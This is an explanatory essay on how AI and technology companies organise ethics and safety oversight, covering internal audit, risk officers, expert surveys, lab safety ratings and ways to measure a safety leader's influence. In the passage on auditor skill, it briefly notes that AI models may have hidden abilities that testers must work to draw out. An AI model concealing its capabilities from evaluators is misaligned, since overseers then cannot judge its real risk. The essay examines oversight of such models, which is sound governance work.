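For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed "ethics owners", their term for people whom technology companies had made responsible for ethics. They argued that three beliefs common in Silicon Valley limit what ethics owners can do. The first is that talented engineers can be trusted to make good decisions without outside help. The second is that every problem has a technical solution, so an ethical dispute turns into a search for a checklist or software. The third is that the market sets the limits of what a company can reasonably do.

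These beliefs can weaken an ethics owner even when no one openly resists. Suppose a team is building a tool that guesses people's emotions from their faces. The ethics owner may persuade the team to test it on a wider range of faces, because that is an engineering task. Asking whether the company should sell the tool at all is much harder. The company can then point to a completed review even though no one raised the most important question.

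Sanna Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, drew on about 25 interviews with people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies. They found that official policies often had little connection with what product teams did. The staff described several obstacles:

- Product launches came first, and ethics work could delay them.
- Companies rewarded teams for reaching numerical targets, and the benefits of ethics work are difficult to express as a number.
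- Frequent reorganizations cost the staff their contacts and their knowledge of who did what.

These people had little formal power, so they had to rely on persuasion and personal relationships. Raising a problem could therefore harm their careers, especially if they came from marginalized groups.

AI labs seem to face obstacles similar to those described in the interviews. OpenAI tested GPT-4o for about a week to meet a launch date, and both OpenAI and Google have repeatedly moved their safety and ethics teams. These examples make the comparison more convincing, but they don't prove that the interviews describe AI labs accurately.

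Risk may be easier to quantify at frontier labs. Safety staff can report the share of hacking tasks a model completed and compare it with a published threshold, while someone worried about an invasion of privacy often has no similar measure. Safety staff can also cite the thresholds as rules, so they don't have to rely entirely on persuasion.

Both studies rely on people who did the ethics work and agreed to talk about it. Their managers might say that the ethics staff had a weak argument in some of the same disputes. Interviews can show how staff lose influence, but not how often they lose it.

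### The three lines of defense

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, proposed in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) that AI companies borrow a standard model from banking. The model separates the people who take risks, the people who monitor them, and internal auditors who check whether the whole system works.

In an AI lab, researchers and product managers would test their own models and install safeguards, while a separate risk team would set the rules for those tests and question the results. Internal auditors would normally check this work rather than repeat it. For example, they might compare ten test reports with the raw records and ask why two bad results are missing from the reports.

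The auditors report to the board, as in the EU Code's model arrangement, so neither the researchers nor the risk team can suppress the audit findings.

Schuett developed the case for auditors in a later article, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. He argued that internal auditors could find risk management practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the danger, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers.

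Internal auditors might have noticed much earlier that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for some contractors. Finding the problem required checking whether a safeguard the company believed it had was actually running, which is part of an auditor's job. Even clever new tests of the model would not have caught the problem.

Schuett also acknowledged that audits slow people down, that senior managers may gain control over the auditors, and that auditors have to be good enough to recognize a bad practice. Lack of skill may be the biggest problem at present, because an accountant can't easily tell whether researchers tried hard enough to draw out a model's hidden abilities. A lab would need some experienced AI researchers on the audit team, and they are expensive and usually prefer research.

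A British parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that this model had given banks a misplaced sense of security. Responsibilities had become blurred, and risk and audit staff had lacked the status to challenge the people making money. This looks much like the failure we would expect from Ellul and Yerramilli's results when risk managers are weak.

Embedded assessors such as METR already do some of this work on selected subjects. An internal auditor could inspect contracts, security records and abandoned tests year-round, though the public might never learn the results. A lab would benefit from both, and the auditor could tell the assessors where to look.

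### What experts recommended in 2023

In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked experts how far they agreed with 50 statements about what labs trying to build AGI should do. They invited 92 people from the labs, universities and civil society, and 51 replied.

Support was strongest for testing and outside scrutiny. For example, 98% agreed at least somewhat that labs should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous abilities and let third parties audit their models. Most respondents also favored a chief risk officer and an internal audit function.

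The survey is useful as history because the experts answered it before OpenAI and Anthropic published their safety frameworks. It shows that neither post was a fringe idea in 2023. But the experts were recommending practices, and few could have seen a risk officer at work in an AI lab, because hardly any existed. People with strong views may also have been more likely to reply.

### What the governance ratings measure

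Two organizations have since graded the labs themselves. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies for its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. The overall grade covers several subjects, including governance and accountability.

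SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how well companies manage risk. In its 2025 ratings, Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The scores cover how each company divides responsibility for risk, as well as how it identifies, measures and reduces it.

Anthropic ranked first or joint first in both ratings, and every company fell short. However, the scores depend more on published policies than on conduct. A lab can raise its score by describing an excellent risk officer even if the CEO ignores that officer, and it gets little credit for following good advice if it hasn't written the procedure down. The Future of Life Institute's index includes some evidence about behavior, such as test results, but its panel can't observe launch meetings.

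The 2025 grades are also partly out of date, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have since replaced or revised their frameworks. The ratings still help show which companies have told the public who is responsible for what, but they can't show whether a dedicated risk executive has ever changed a decision.

### Records that could show influence

For every significant release, labs could record the planned launch date, what the safety leader recommended before meeting the executives, and what the executives decided. These records would be better evidence of whether the safety leader changes decisions than any outside rating. The recommendation should be recorded before the meeting because a safety leader who already knows what the CEO wants may ask for less.

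The number of delayed releases is an unreliable measure of a risk executive's influence, even though delays are its most visible sign. A lab may blame safety for a delay when the product wasn't ready anyway, and a low count may mean that staff fixed problems early. A record of the executive's influence should therefore also include changes to safeguards and training, along with who asked for them.

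The number of overruled recommendations is just as ambiguous, because a safety leader who is never overruled may have stopped making unwelcome recommendations. An outside evaluator could review a sample of the same evidence without knowing the lab's decision. If the evaluator regularly recommended stronger measures than the safety leader had, self-censorship would be a likely explanation.

How long risk executives stay in their posts could show whether acting independently hurts their careers. Both of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officers have stayed longer than OpenAI's most recent head of preparedness, but this means little by itself, since AI executives change jobs often. Comparing safety leaders with product leaders at the same lab would be more informative, as would checking whether safety leaders tend to leave soon after opposing a launch.

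Even with complete records of releases, researchers would need years to get a clear answer. Suppose a strong safety role doubles the share of launches that a lab delays, from 10% to 20%. Researchers would need roughly 200 launches with such a role and 200 without one to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Six labs with ten major launches a year each would take almost seven years to reach 400.

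Smaller decisions would provide evidence much sooner. A lab often decides whether to extend a test, add a safeguard or give a safety team more computing power, and the safety leader's advice could affect any of these decisions.

If New York required labs to appoint a senior safety officer, researchers could test the effect as the Dodd-Frank studies did, by comparing the labs that had to create the post with those that already had it. But they would have only a handful of labs instead of 94 banks, so one unusual company could determine the result.
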